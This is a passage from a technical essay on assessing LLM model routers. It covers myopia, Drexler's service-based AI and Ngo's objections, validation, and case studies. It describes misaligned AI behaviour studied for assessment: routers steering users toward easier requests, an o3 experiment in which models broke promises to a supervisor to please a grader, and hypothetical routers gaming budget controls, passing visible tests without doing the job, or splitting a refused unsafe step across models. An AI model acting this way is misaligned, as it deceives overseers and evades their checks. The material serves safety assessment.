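Choosing among versions most resembles population-based training, because the operator copies the winner's weights and repeats the process. It is usually much weaker, since Krueger and colleagues used populations of up to 1,000, whereas a company might compare four versions a quarter. It can only favour an effect that one of the versions already has by accident. Tuning λ gives the outer loop even less control, because one number can't encode a plan for particular users, but it can still move a service towards a point where people with hard requests have left.

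ChatGPT's router may be a real example of the last row if OpenAI withdrew it from free accounts because it reduced daily active users, which The Decoder describes as a key measure of success for the company. But OpenAI's managers made that decision, and it was not something the router had learned to do.

No one has yet shown a deployed router giving worse answers now in order to make later requests easier.

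Giving one group of users a different version of the router for several months can reveal changes in their habits. But if the operator then releases whichever version scored higher, this outer loop also rewards versions that made their users easier to satisfy. Reassigning users to versions every day would work like context swapping, since no version would benefit from the habits it created, but it would also make retention impossible to compare. It would be better to use the long experiment to measure changes in users, and to choose between versions by their results on a fixed set of requests.

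### A test for routers

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers of how a live comparison can favour the worse model. People who receive an excellent draft of a routine email come back with a harder writing task, while people who receive a bland one ask for another routine email. The better model is at least as good on both kinds of task, but because it gets more of the harder ones, its overall success rate is 81%, against the other's 87%.

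An assessor can adapt this to test whether a router is myopic. Simulated users each make two requests, the first of which is always routine. Model A succeeds on 95% of routine requests and 70% of difficult ones, and model B succeeds on 90% and 30%. The second request is difficult for 80% of users whose first request went to A, but for only 10% of those whose first request went to B. The table compares the obvious policy of always choosing A with one that exploits the users' behaviour.

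| | Always A | B for routine requests, A for difficult ones |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first request | 95% | 90% |
| Users who bring a difficult request next | 80% | 10% |
| Success on the second request | 75% | 88% |
| Average success | 85% | 89% |

A is better on both kinds of request, so a myopic router should always choose it. A router that sends routine requests to B gives up 5 points now and gains 13 on the next request. But only 7% of its users get a difficult task done, compared with 56% when the router always chooses A.

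The test needs a control version in which the second request comes from a fixed mix, regardless of the first answer. This removes the incentive to influence the second request, so any routine requests the router sends to B reflect poor learning. If B gets a clearly larger share of routine requests when answers do affect later requests, training has led the router to act on the incentive.

The assessor should test the whole process, including whatever the operator uses to select versions or tune λ. A frozen threshold classifier trained on old preference votes will pass if tested alone, because nothing in its training data depends on later requests, but the process that selects its next version may fail. The assessor also needs to repeat the test many times. If a process fails in a third of runs, as Q-learning did, five runs will all pass about 13% of the time, and ten runs about 2%.

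Li's method of splitting a score is useful on live traffic, where nobody can control how users behave, because it separates the change in performance on the same requests from the change in the mix of requests. In the example, the second policy does 3 points worse on the mix that the first policy produces, but the easier mix it produces adds 7, for a net gain of 4. The router's decline would be visible in success rates for each kind of request, but not on a dashboard that reported only average success.

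Li also proves a condition under which an operator can safely ignore this problem. A test on a fixed set of requests and a live test must rank the two versions the same way if the difference between them on the fixed set is at least as large as the shift in the mix times the range of the new version's success rates. Here, a shift of 35 percentage points times a range of 20 points gives 7 points, which is more than the 3-point difference, so the two tests may give different rankings. If the mix could shift by only 10 percentage points, the product would be 2 points and the rankings would have to match. The method depends on sorting requests finely enough, because a shift from easy to hard emails goes undetected if both count as "writing".

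### Routers that act over several turns

Some routers are not meant to be myopic. In *xRouter*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to handle a task in up to three turns. It could answer directly, call other models and write its own answer from their replies, or pass on one of their answers unchanged, which it rarely did in practice.

Its reward is

success × (K − λ × total cost)

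where success is 1 or 0 and K is here a fixed bonus, not the number of models. A failed task earns nothing, however little it cost. This gives a different result from the standard rule on very hard tasks. Take one that a small model solves 2% of the time and a large one 12%, with costs of 0.05 and 0.50, and set K and λ to 1. The standard rule scores them at −0.03 and −0.38 and picks the small model. Under xRouter's reward they are worth 0.019 and 0.06 on average, so the large model wins. When failure is likely anyway, the reward gives the router little reason to save money.

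Qian and colleagues also count cost and success over a whole episode, to discourage early savings that make later steps harder. An early call can therefore earn credit for a result two turns later. In their training, an episode covered only the router's own steps on one task. The tasks came from fixed collections, so the router's answer to one task could not influence which came next. If an operator retrained the router on live conversations and rewarded each conversation as a whole, the episode would include users' later requests, and training could reveal an incentive to steer those requests.

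Qian and colleagues report no reward gaming. They were mainly disappointed that training kept producing simple routines in which the router analyses the request, picks a model and formats the reply. More elaborate strategies, such as switching models in response to intermediate results, did not emerge. This is only mild evidence against long-range scheming by routers of this size, because the training tasks were mostly reasoning problems with answers that a program can check, which offer fewer opportunities for gaming than users' reactions do.

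The cost weight, λ, also didn't control cost reliably. On the MATH-500 set of maths problems, raising λ from 1 to 2 cut the average cost per question by about a third, but raising it from 2 to 3 increased the cost by about 31%. When the team enlarged the pool of models, the router chose stronger and more expensive ones more often. An operator can't assume that such a router will respond to λ as predictably as one that applies the standard rule.

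### Learning to please the grader

A router that is itself a language model may also represent that something is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

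| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The pattern was similar for a second honesty task and for harmless preferences about coding style, although the rise for coding style was weaker on some tasks. When the documents described conflicts between users and leadership or the law, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that the gap grew simply because later versions absorbed documents better.

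The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, but it is good evidence that reinforcement learning can have this effect. It also weakens the argument from myopia for routers of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that myopic training removes one incentive to cheat over several steps but doesn't guarantee that a model won't. A language model may already have that tendency from earlier training.

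None of this carries over to a linear classifier such as OrcaRouter, which has no representation of a grader and no beliefs that a document could change. If its grader's preferences change, its choices change only after new rewards have altered its weights, whereas the late o3 version changed its behaviour after training on documents alone. A linear router can still learn behaviour that looks similar. If exam-style questions were graded strictly in the training data, it may send anything that resembles an exam to the strongest model and so look better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. An assessor can check for this by rewording benchmark questions as everyday requests.

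The question is open for xRouter and Router-R1, since Højmark and colleagues did not test routers. Their method would be easy to adapt. One copy of the router would train on documents saying that its grader rewards calling the most expensive model first and that users prefer a cheap, quick attempt. A second copy would train on documents saying the reverse. If each copy's first calls follow what its documents say the grader rewards, the router is reward-seeking. If the copies behave the same way, the result would be harder to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues found that models could recall such claims accurately when asked and still fail to apply them during a task.

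## Judging whether agency concentrates in the coordinator

Every request passes through the router, however small it is and however short its time horizon. Some people think that position is itself a reason for concern. They argue that if a system consists of many narrow models and one component that assigns the work, the planning and the goals will end up in that component. The argument is older than language-model routers and began as an objection to a proposal for building advanced AI without a single powerful agent.

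### Many services and the parts that coordinate them

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that very capable AI could take the form of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of services that each perform a task of limited scope and duration. One of his main examples is a translation system, which might draw on deep knowledge of history and chemistry but has no goal beyond the text it is translating, and wouldn't gain one by learning more chemistry. Together, the services could do whatever a general agent could, including develop new services.

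Drexler treats matching tasks to services as one more service. He describes a translation model in which a "managerial component" sends fragments of each sentence to a few of thousands of small networks, whose specialities emerged in training. He also suggests representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, so that each task can go to the nearest service. The simplest learned routers work in a similar way, such as the one that looks up similar past requests. But when no service is near enough, Drexler's system can have a new one built, whereas a router can only pick from its pool.

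Jobs above this level include asking users what they want, configuring systems, supplying resources and monitoring quality. Drexler argues that these are bounded too, since each has to finish without using too much time or too many resources. He also argues that the whole collection isn't one agent, because services can compete for a task or criticize each other's proposals, and a client can consult one without the other.

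### The objection about the overseer

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, accepts that many services can be bounded and myopic but doubts that the service overseeing them can be. Combining modules to perform arbitrary new tasks seems to require a broad understanding of the world. The overseer would also need to carry out and monitor complicated plans, so its training episodes might have to be arbitrarily long. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them, and the safety of each service would provide little protection.

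Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about whether a system divided this way could compete with a unified one. Ngo doubts it. To write his critique, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout, and he doesn't see how separate services could share that job.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the related argument that competition favors agents, because users want results more than advice and human involvement slows a system down. If a human supervisor's review takes half the time of each trading decision, a faster trading program can at most double the overall speed. Gwern adds that agency improves thinking. A system acts when it chooses which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult, and one that learns to make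 these choices well will outperform one that can't.

Routing is a choice of this kind, so Gwern's argument implies that routers will gradually change from fixed classifiers into learners that explore, and then into planners. Such designs exist, but they support this prediction only modestly, because OrcaRouter's results from partial feedback are weak and xRouter's routines are simple.

### Drexler's answers

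Almost any long-term goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a service with a bounded task would not plan for the long term, so it would not adopt these subgoals unless they helped before the task ended.

This answer is weaker for services that write plans. A planner that works for an hour is bounded, but its plan may take years to carry out and may include acquiring resources. In a later essay, Drexler addresses this by contrasting agents, which may hide their plans inside themselves, with what he calls agencies, which write their plans out where people can read them and give each task limits on time and budget. *Role Architectures*, another of his essays, recommends giving each AI system a specific role with designated inputs and actions. A router that outputs only a model's name fits this description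 very well.

Drexler also expects people to keep the strategic decisions. He grants that machines will take over decisions where speed matters, but argues that a system able to make excellent strategic decisions could equally well suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Routing is one of the fast decisions, since nobody can approve ten million choices a day, but people could still set the router's objective, cost weight and pool. Ngo thinks people will lose strategic roles too, because it will be more efficient to leave them out. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep the executive, and it might then give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

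Drexler can answer Gwern with his argument that optimizing a system to do a narrow task at low cost removes abilities the task doesn't need, much as a racing car has no room for passengers. The argument is especially strong for routers, because an expensive router uses up the savings that justify it.

Drexler revisited the report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, after large language models arrived. He conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. He also acknowledged that a single model can provide many services, which undercuts much of his argument that general agents are more complicated. But he still saw practical applications moving towards combinations of different models. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) also treats the choice between bounded services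 and more integrated agents as unsettled, and describes trade-offs between autonomy, robustness and oversight.

The general dispute depends on how well future work divides into parts, but an assessor can check which of the coordinator's tasks an existing router does.

### What a coordinator does

The word "coordinator" covers at least six functions, and a component can perform one without the others.

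| Function | Frozen threshold classifier | Frozen predictor that picks the highest score | Online bandit router | Router trained by reinforcement learning over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting a task | No | No | No | It can, by sending different questions to different models |
| Keeping state | No | No | Records of each model's rewards, but no progress on a task | Its own text, until the task ends |
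| Setting subgoals | No | No | No | It can, by deciding what to find out next |
| Allocating resources | Only through the operator's cutoff | Only through the cost weight | Sometimes, if it manages a budget | Yes, by deciding how many calls to make |
| Deciding when to stop | No | No | No | Yes, up to a fixed limit |

Most routers perform only the first function in full. Products may add some of the others in ordinary code. Microsoft's service, for example, may keep a conversation on one model, which requires remembering the last choice but no planning. A cascade decides when to stop, but only by checking one answer at a time.

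Ngo's overseer needs nearly all of these functions, especially the ability to set subgoals and remember how the plan is going. Neither a bandit router nor Router-R1 comes close to managing an open-ended project. A bandit router has a long memory but can't use it to plan. Router-R1 can set subgoals, but it makes at most four calls and then starts afresh.

In a coding agent, the model that the router picks usually does the planning. It reads the code, breaks the job into steps, runs the tools and decides when the work is finished. An assessor looking for Ngo's overseer in such a product should therefore start with that model. The router still matters because it chooses that model and may switch to another halfway through a job.

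### Leverage without goals

A component has leverage if a small change in it makes a large difference to what happens. Leverage is separate from goal-directedness. A railway switch has leverage because it determines where every train on the line goes, but it has no goal. A chess program on someone's phone steers strongly towards checkmate and affects almost nothing else. The fact that every request passes through the router therefore shows that the router has leverage, but concluding that the agency is there requires separate evidence that the router is goal-directed.

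A router differs from a railway switch because a signaller sets the switch for each train, while the router sets itself according to what it learned in training. It is more like a switch that somebody has adjusted repeatedly until passengers complained less. Such a switch could favour a bad route because passengers on it rarely complain. That would be a serious fault in the target of reducing complaints, but the switch would still have no plan for the passengers.

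Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes at length, drew the line between tools and agents differently. A tool works out which action scores best and displays the result, while an agent also takes that action. Google Maps is a tool because the driver can ignore its route. A router that picks the highest score is an agent by this definition, since it sends the request without asking anyone. But a thermostat that compared two settings and applied the better one would be an agent too. Karnofsky's distinction is useful for checking whether a person can intervene before the choice takes effect, but of little use for judging whether the component plans.

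Gwern uses the same maps to show how much a tool can do without goals. Millions of drivers follow the maps' directions, so choosing the best route for each driver separately can make traffic worse for everyone. Routers can cause similar congestion. Suppose one model always takes 10 seconds to answer, and another takes 1 second for every tenth of the traffic it receives. A router that minimizes each request's delay keeps choosing the second model as long as it takes less than 10 seconds. Nearly all the traffic ends up there, and everyone waits about 10 seconds. Splitting the traffic evenly would cut the average wait to 7.5 seconds.

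Drexler uses the word "tropism", as in a plant's growth towards light, for a system's tendency to move in a direction that no part of it plans. For example, if popular routers favour models whose answers users accept, developers gain traffic by tuning their models for acceptance, and the market drifts that way. Drexler thinks it can be useful to describe such a drift as a will, but a mistake to conclude that the system has the other properties of a willful agent. However, he also writes that there is "no bright line" between agents and non-agents, and that connected services could develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

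### When a 1% error is large

A router's leverage can justify concern even if the router has no agency. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and its router sends 1% of them, or 100,000, to the wrong model. If the right model would succeed on 80% of those requests and the wrong one on 60%, the router causes 20,000 extra failures a day.

How much this matters to any one person depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose a million users make ten requests each day. If the errors are random, fewer than one user in 200 gets two or more of them on a given day, and most people would attribute an occasional bad answer to chance. But a router makes the same choice whenever it sees the same features. If the errors all fall on people who write in a particular dialect, 10,000 people get the wrong model for all ten requests every day.

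Systematic errors are also easy to miss. Suppose they lower the success rate by 20 points on 1% of requests. The service's overall success rate would fall only from 80% to 79.8%. If an operator graded a random sample of 10,000 requests, only about 100 would come from the affected group, and the typical sampling error would be 0.4 points, twice the overall drop. Grading 400 requests from that group alone would reveal the problem, because the sampling error would be about 2.5 points, far smaller than the 20-point drop.

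People who choose models for themselves probably make more mistakes than a router does. But their mistakes vary from person to person, and someone who keeps getting poor answers can try another model. A router can make the same mistake for many users, who may be unable to see or avoid it.

Central control also has an advantage. Drexler points out that when many machines share what they learn, as self-driving cars can, developers can correct a new error for the whole fleet after it happens once, so each of N machines has at most about a 1 in N chance of meeting it. An operator can likewise correct a router for all its users in one update, but only once someone notices the problem. If the error above goes unnoticed for a month, it affects three million requests.

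A fixed lookup table that made the same errors as a learned router would do as much damage, so the case for testing a high-traffic router separately on each kind of request doesn't depend on whether the router is an agent.

### Evidence that a router pursues an outcome

To show that agency had moved into a router, an assessor would need to find an outcome that the router preserves when its circumstances change. The circumstances that matter most are the model pool, the prices and the reward channel, which is whatever delivers the router's training signal. Suppose a router trained on users' thumbs-up sends many requests to two models that flatter people, and the suspected outcome is flattery. The table shows what each type of router would probably do after three changes, made separately. The last row assumes a router that does pursue flattery.

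| | One flattering model leaves the pool | Thumbs-up stop counting as reward | Both flattering models leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen threshold classifier | Applies its old cutoff to whatever models remain | No change | Flattery mostly ends |
| Frozen predictor that picks the highest score | Picks the next-highest model, probably the other flatterer | No change | Flattery mostly ends |
| Online bandit router | Moves to the other flatterer, perhaps after more ratings | Gradually follows the new reward | Flattery mostly ends |
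| Multi-turn router that pursues flattery | Moves to the other flatterer | No change unless someone retrains it | Asks an honest model to praise the user |

A router's response to a single change can be misleading about whether it pursues an outcome. A frozen router keeps choosing flattering models after the reward changes, but only because nothing in it updates. A bandit router finds a second flattering model when the first is removed, but only because flattery is still rewarded, and it stops when the operator corrects the reward. A router that picks the model with the highest predicted score comes closer to pursuing an outcome. It ranks every model by the old target and picks the next one if its first choice is removed, though it can't do anything once no models are left.

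The last column is the most informative because it shows whether the router can reach the outcome by a means that nobody put on its list. A router that writes its own queries can do this, unlike one that outputs only a name, so an assessor should read what it writes after each change.

A router can pass this test harmlessly. If Router-R1 loses the model it uses most and still gets correct answers by querying another one more carefully, it has preserved an outcome its operator wants by new means. Passing is worrying when nobody asked for the preserved outcome. xRouter shows little sign of preserving outcomes of either kind, since its costs did not stay steady when its pool of models grew.

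### Whether relearning after a price change counts

A router that changes its choices after a price change is often only repeating a calculation, though it may look as if it is pursuing something. In the worked example with a cost weight of 0.05, the failing test went to the large model, which scored 0.60 against the small model's 0.44. If the large model's price rises from 4 cents to 10, its score falls to 0.30 and the request goes to the small model. The router applies the same rule to the new prices and preserves neither predicted quality, which drops from 0.80 to 0.45, nor spending, which drops from 4 cents to 0.2.

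A bandit router may instead have to relearn, moving traffic away from the more expensive model as that model's rewards fall. This shows that the learning rule works, but not that the router has a goal apart from its reward, because it would have sent the model more traffic just as readily if the model's rewards had risen.

ParetoBandit is a harder case. It brought spending back close to the operator's ceiling after a price swing, so it preserved an outcome through a disturbance and meets the test as stated. But the operator chose that outcome, and a programmer wrote the rule that restores it. The test should also require that the outcome or the means of reaching it came from training, not from the operator's instructions. Relearning after a price change doesn't meet that condition.

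Drexler separates three levels that are easy to confuse: the trained system, the learning algorithm that produces it, and the developers who choose the algorithm. When a frozen router adapts only because its operator retrains it, the adaptation belongs to the learning algorithm and the developers. An online bandit router combines the trained system and the learning algorithm in one program, so it can look more like an agent than a frozen router with the same objective. Drexler warns that designers can merge levels this way and argues that keeping them separate gives people more places to intervene.

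An assessor can find out which level is responsible by changing the price in two copies of the router, one that keeps learning and one with its updates switched off. If only the learning copy adapts, the adaptation came from relearning. If both adapt, the price is probably an input to a formula, which the assessor can confirm by reading the code. If the router is itself a language model, both copies might adapt because the new price appears in their instructions, and the assessor would then need to check what the adaptation was meant to keep constant.

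Interfering with the record of prices would be a much stronger sign of agency. Suppose a budget controller blocks any model whose average cost per request is too high. A router could send that model a stream of trivial requests, which cost little, to bring the average down and keep the model available for later use. Each of those requests wastes a little money now, and a myopic router would gain nothing in return. Finding this pattern in a router's logs would be good evidence that the router was planning.

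## Choosing how much scrutiny a router gets

Searching a router's logs for signs of planning takes skilled people a lot of time, and most routers have no means of planning. An assessor can ask four questions to decide which routers justify that effort. Every router needs ordinary validation, which means testing it on new requests before each release. Some also need loop monitoring, which means regularly checking live traffic for changes caused by the router's own choices. A few need tests for learned goals, which are experiments to find out whether training has given the router an aim that it pursues by new means when its circumstances change.

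| Question | Answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the router learn from its own traffic after release, directly or through retraining? | No | Ordinary validation |
| | Yes | Add loop monitoring |
| How far ahead does its credit reach? | One request | Nothing more |
| | Several steps of one task | Add tests for learned goals |
| | Users' later requests, including when the operator picks versions by retention | Add loop monitoring, and test the whole process for myopia |
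| How far do the pool's models differ in safety? | Little | Nothing more |
| | A lot | Validate safety for each kind of request, and add fixed rules |
| Who sets λ? | The operator | Log changes, and take losses that λ causes to whoever set it |
| | The customer | Validate at every setting |
| | Software | Monitor it as a loop |

A large safety gap is not enough reason to test a router for learned goals. In tests by Kassem and colleagues, one router sent 96% of harmful prompts to a model that complied, but it was a frozen classifier with two options. Fifty harmful prompts were enough to reveal the gap.

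### What ordinary validation should include

A router that only just passes validation often fails in use. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, 32% of the deployed audit winners then exceeded the limit on wrong answers or fell short on the share of requests they had to answer. Requiring routers to clear both limits by a five-point margin cut the failure rate to 7%, and a ten-point margin cut it to under 2%. A margin rules out some cheaper routers and sometimes leaves none to deploy. At least one router qualified in 86% of cases with a ten-point margin, compared with 92% without a margin.

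Validation should also check that the router's choices depend usefully on the request. *Auto Routing Benchmark*, by LiteLLM, a maker of software that passes requests to many providers' models, compared two routers with a shuffled assignment of requests to models at the same cost. Both routers cut costs by about 58%, but only the one that matched requests by meaning did significantly better than the shuffled assignment. The other scored complexity by fixed rules.

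A router's forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without showing which requests the small model will fail. In an example from *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, for every request, a router predicts a 90% chance that the small model will succeed, which matches the model's true average. If the large model succeeds 99% of the time and the operator wants 98% overall, about 89% of traffic has to go to the large model, so routing saves little.

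### Running both models on a sample

*Your Model Router Is a Load Balancer That Cannot See the Load* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that operators can't know whether the cheap model would have been good enough for a request unless they run both models. LiteLLM offers shadow audits of this kind, which send the same requests to every router being compared. Its documentation advises operators to settle the grading rubric beforehand and warns that a router can match their difficulty labels and still pick models that answer badly.

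Suppose an operator takes 10,000 random requests, gets answers from both models in a two-model pool, and has people grade them without knowing which model wrote which. On 80% of the requests, both answers are right or both are wrong. On the other 20%, only one is right. If the model that the router passed over wins 1,100 of these and the router's choice wins 900, the passed-over answers are more accurate by 200 in 10,000, or 2 points. The 95% margin of error is approximately

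1.96 × √(share of pairs that disagree / number of pairs) = 1.96 × √(0.20 / 10,000) = 0.0088

or 0.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Whether the 2 points were worth buying depends on the prices.

| Graded pairs | Margin of error | Grading time, at two minutes per answer | Chance of seeing no case of a harm that affects one request in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 points | 7 hours | 99% |
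| 800 | 3.1 points | 53 hours | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 667 hours | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 points | 67,000 hours | Practically zero |

The audit of commercial routers by Wang and colleagues used 800 queries and had margins of 1.1 to 2.8 points, so these figures are realistic, though slightly optimistic. A true difference of 0.9 points would exceed the margin in only about half of samples of 10,000. The difference would have to be about 1.3 points for the operator to detect it four times out of five.

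Grading is the main expense. With a large model at 4 cents per request, the extra answers for 10,000 pairs cost at most $400. Using a model judge is much cheaper than paying people for 667 hours of grading, but it has its own biases.

Random sampling is poorly suited to detecting rare harms. If an operator finds no dangerous answers in a sample of 10,000, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 a day for a service with ten million daily requests. Tests that target specific harms are far more efficient, but they cover only harms that somebody has thought of.

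### Measures for a router that keeps learning

A floor on exploration guarantees each model a minimum share of requests, so that every model's record stays current. If ten models each get at least 1%, about 9% of requests go to models other than the favourite. If those models' success rate is 10 points lower, the floor reduces overall success by 0.9 points. Exploration can also improve routing enough to make up for this loss. Bao and colleagues tested versions of OrcaRouter that started with empty records, and the one that had to try every model a set number of times scored about a point higher than the ordinary one.

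An exploration floor, which sends every model a minimum share of requests, should not apply to high-stakes requests. If one model gives unsafe answers to 40% of them, a 1% floor means that at least 0.4% will get an unsafe answer from that model, however much the router has learned. Exploration also does not correct a bad reward. If users rate flattering answers highly, a router that learns from those ratings will use the extra data to identify the most flattering model sooner.

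Freezing updates stops the loop and gives the assessor a router that stays the same during testing, but the router then can't respond when a model improves or fails. An operator can compromise by updating a copy, validating it, and releasing it once a month. Where feedback is as weak as in the experiment with the self-training router, monthly checks are probably enough. However, a frozen router keeps any bad behavior it has already learned, and the models behind it can still change.

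A change log records the date of every change to λ, the reward, the grader, the pool and the router. Keeping one takes very little effort, and without it an assessor can't tell whether the router's behavior changed because of a new cost weight or because of learned drift. GitLab's *Intelligent Model Selection* describes a similar plan to measure quality, delay and cost for each candidate model before writing the routing, record the design in a decision document, and release the router behind a switch that allows a quick return to the old system.

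Customers can't log changes that a provider doesn't announce. tianpan.co's *The Provider Auto-Router That Quietly Routed Your Premium Traffic To Haiku* (2026) warns that the meaning of "auto" changes with the provider's economics while the customer's code stays the same. A customer can watch for this by sending the same few test requests on a schedule and noting which model answers. This catches a change that affects all requests, but would miss one that affects only requests unlike the test ones.

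### Rules for high-stakes requests

Suppose a cheap model answers 99% of requests correctly, and the other 1% are questions about drug interactions, which it always gets wrong. In this example from *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, an operator aiming for 99% average accuracy could send every request to the cheap model. The paper recommends setting a minimum quality for each segment of traffic. For requests that must go to the large model, it recommends a rule that always sends them there, rather than a penalty in the router's objective.

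If such a rule moves 2% of ten million daily requests from a 0.2-cent model to a 4-cent one, it costs an extra $7,600 a day. Choosing a model for its safety record can also increase refusals of harmless requests. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the least harmful of 44 models refused such requests at 1.62 times the median rate, which a test of harm alone would not reveal.

A rule also works only if the requests it covers can be identified. Microsoft (2026) says its router accepts images but ignores them when choosing a model. The router might therefore treat a photograph of a pill bottle, sent with the words "can I take this?", as an easy question.

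### Results by language and user group

Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, tested whether simple routers treat the same content differently when people write it in non-standard English. One router judged complexity by length. Across 37,704 pairs of sentences, each an English learner's original and its corrected version, it sent the original to a weaker model tier than the correction 1,272 times and to a stronger one 474 times. Learners often leave out small words, which shortens the text, so the router scored it as simpler. Speakers of African American English also leave out small words and may write "when X air" for "when did X air". Routers that used a standard readability formula erred in the opposite direction, so an assessor can't assume the direction of the bias.

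Each group needs its own sample, so keeping the 0.9-point margin for 20 groups would take 200,000 graded pairs. Most operators would have to accept wider margins or test only the groups most at risk. They also need to know which group each request belongs to, which may mean collecting or guessing sensitive information. Even then, a group's average can hide poor results for a smaller group within it.

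### Rewording the same request

A paraphrase test rewords requests without changing their meaning and counts how often the router picks a different model. It takes few resources because nobody has to run the models or grade answers. OrcaRouter's tie-breaking rule picks the model with the higher average reward in training whenever the top two predicted rewards are within 0.02 of each other. The rule reduced the rate of changed choices from 16.7% to 2.4% but lowered the benchmark score by 0.86 points.

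That is a large loss, because the submitted router was only 1.77 points ahead of always using the best single model, and the rule removed nearly half of that lead. The rule may still be worth having when the tied models differ in safety, since rewording a request could otherwise send it to the less safe one.

Stable choices can still be wrong. A router that sends everything to one model passes the test perfectly, and so does one that always underestimates queries in a particular dialect. The assessor should therefore include paraphrases that reflect how different groups of users write.

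### Three worked assessments

The three routers below, and all their numbers, are invented.

A company's help desk uses a classifier to choose between a small model and a large one. The classifier learned from checked answers, and nobody retrains it on its own traffic. The IT department sets λ. On a test set of sensitive requests, one model gives unsafe answers 0.5% of the time and the other 0.8%. Even a router that picked an unsafe answer whenever either model gave one couldn't exceed 1.3% on that set, the sum of the two rates.

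Ordinary validation is enough here. A sample of 1,000 graded pairs would have a margin of error of 2.8 points, which is probably adequate for a help desk. The assessor can add a paraphrase test and a short change log. The assessment needs repeating if the company adds a model with weaker safeguards or starts retraining on its own logs.

A consumer chat service uses a bandit router that chooses among ten models and updates after every thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each choice is credited only with the rating of the answer it produced. The models' rates of unsafe answers to sensitive requests range from 1% to 15%. A product team sets λ and the reward.

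This router needs loop monitoring. Sensitive requests should follow a fixed rule, with no exploration, while each model should get at least 1% of the other requests. The operator also keeps a frozen copy of the router from the day monitoring began. Each month, the operator compares it with the current router on the same 10,000 requests, using graders who can't see the users' ratings.

Suppose that after three months positive ratings have risen from 78% to 83%, but graders find the live router's choices right 2 percentage points less often than the frozen copy's, a difference larger than the margin of error. The operator should freeze updates and look at answers that users liked but graders marked wrong. If most of them come from a model whose traffic has grown, the operator should change the reward. Tests for learned goals would add little, because the router outputs only a model's name and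 isn't rewarded for later ratings. But if the company starts choosing between router versions by how many users stay, the whole process of training and selection needs a test for myopia.

A coding agent's multi-turn router is itself a language model. It makes up to ten calls per job and writes the instructions for each. In training, it earned a reward when a job's automated tests passed, minus a penalty for cost. Training used a fixed set of jobs, and the developers fixed λ during it. The router no longer learns.

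This is the only one of the three that needs tests for learned goals. The survey in *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes many routers that route each request independently. A test designed for those routers scores one choice at a time, so it could miss a problem that develops over several calls.

The assessor could start with jobs that have weak visible tests and stricter hidden ones. If the finished code passes the visible tests 90% of the time and the hidden ones 86%, the difference may only reflect what the visible tests miss. If it passes the hidden ones only 60% of the time, the assessor should read the instructions the router gave to see whether it asked for code that satisfies the tests without doing the job. The assessor could also make one model refuse an unsafe step, such as switching off a security check, and see whether the router splits that step into harmless-looking parts for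 other models. The test that trains copies on opposite claims about the grader would show whether the router acts on beliefs about what earns reward.

These experiments take several training runs and many hours of reading, and they can miss a goal that nobody thought to test for. The router will also need loop monitoring if the operator later retrains it on live sessions.

### Trusting automatic routing or giving it up

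Some operators have avoided the work by removing their routers. Perez (2026), in *Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours*, explains why the software company Manifest withdrew its router after four months and 7,000 users. A prompt often doesn't show how hard a job is. A request to improve a project's tests may concern a one-page website or the Linux kernel, and the router has no way to distinguish them until a model opens the files. Switching models also loses the 75 to 90% discount on rereading cached text. At a 90% discount, the current model rereads a conversation for a tenth of its normal price, so a new model at a fifth of that price would cost twice as much to read the same text. Perez also found that switching made behaviour inconsistent and everything around the router harder to maintain.

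Michelin, the tyre maker, stopped using automatic model selection as the default in GitHub Copilot in September 2026. *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default* (Masseboeuf, 2026) describes a three-day test of about 700 requests, including tasks that a script could check. The routing log scored each request on reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use, but not on how much damage a mistake would do. New chats at Michelin now open on one of the two cheapest models available there. GitHub added three cost and quality tiers to the automatic mode within days of the tests, so the results come from a version that customers no longer have.

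GitHub argues the opposite in *Getting more from each token*. The conservative setting of its HyDRA router resolved 70.8% of test tasks, as many as OpenRouter's automatic mode, with 3.3 times the savings. GitHub also says it accounts for caching, which at least partly answers one of Perez's objections. However, GitHub is comparing its own product with competitors' products, and the comparison measures completed tasks, so it doesn't address predictability.

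Eisele takes a middle position. He would let a router make routine choices if he could see which model was working and step in when an investigation got stuck. He also points to SWE-Router, which lets a cheap model explore a coding task for a few turns before deciding whether to switch to a stronger one. This gives the router some of the information that Perez says a prompt lacks, although the stronger model has to start over.

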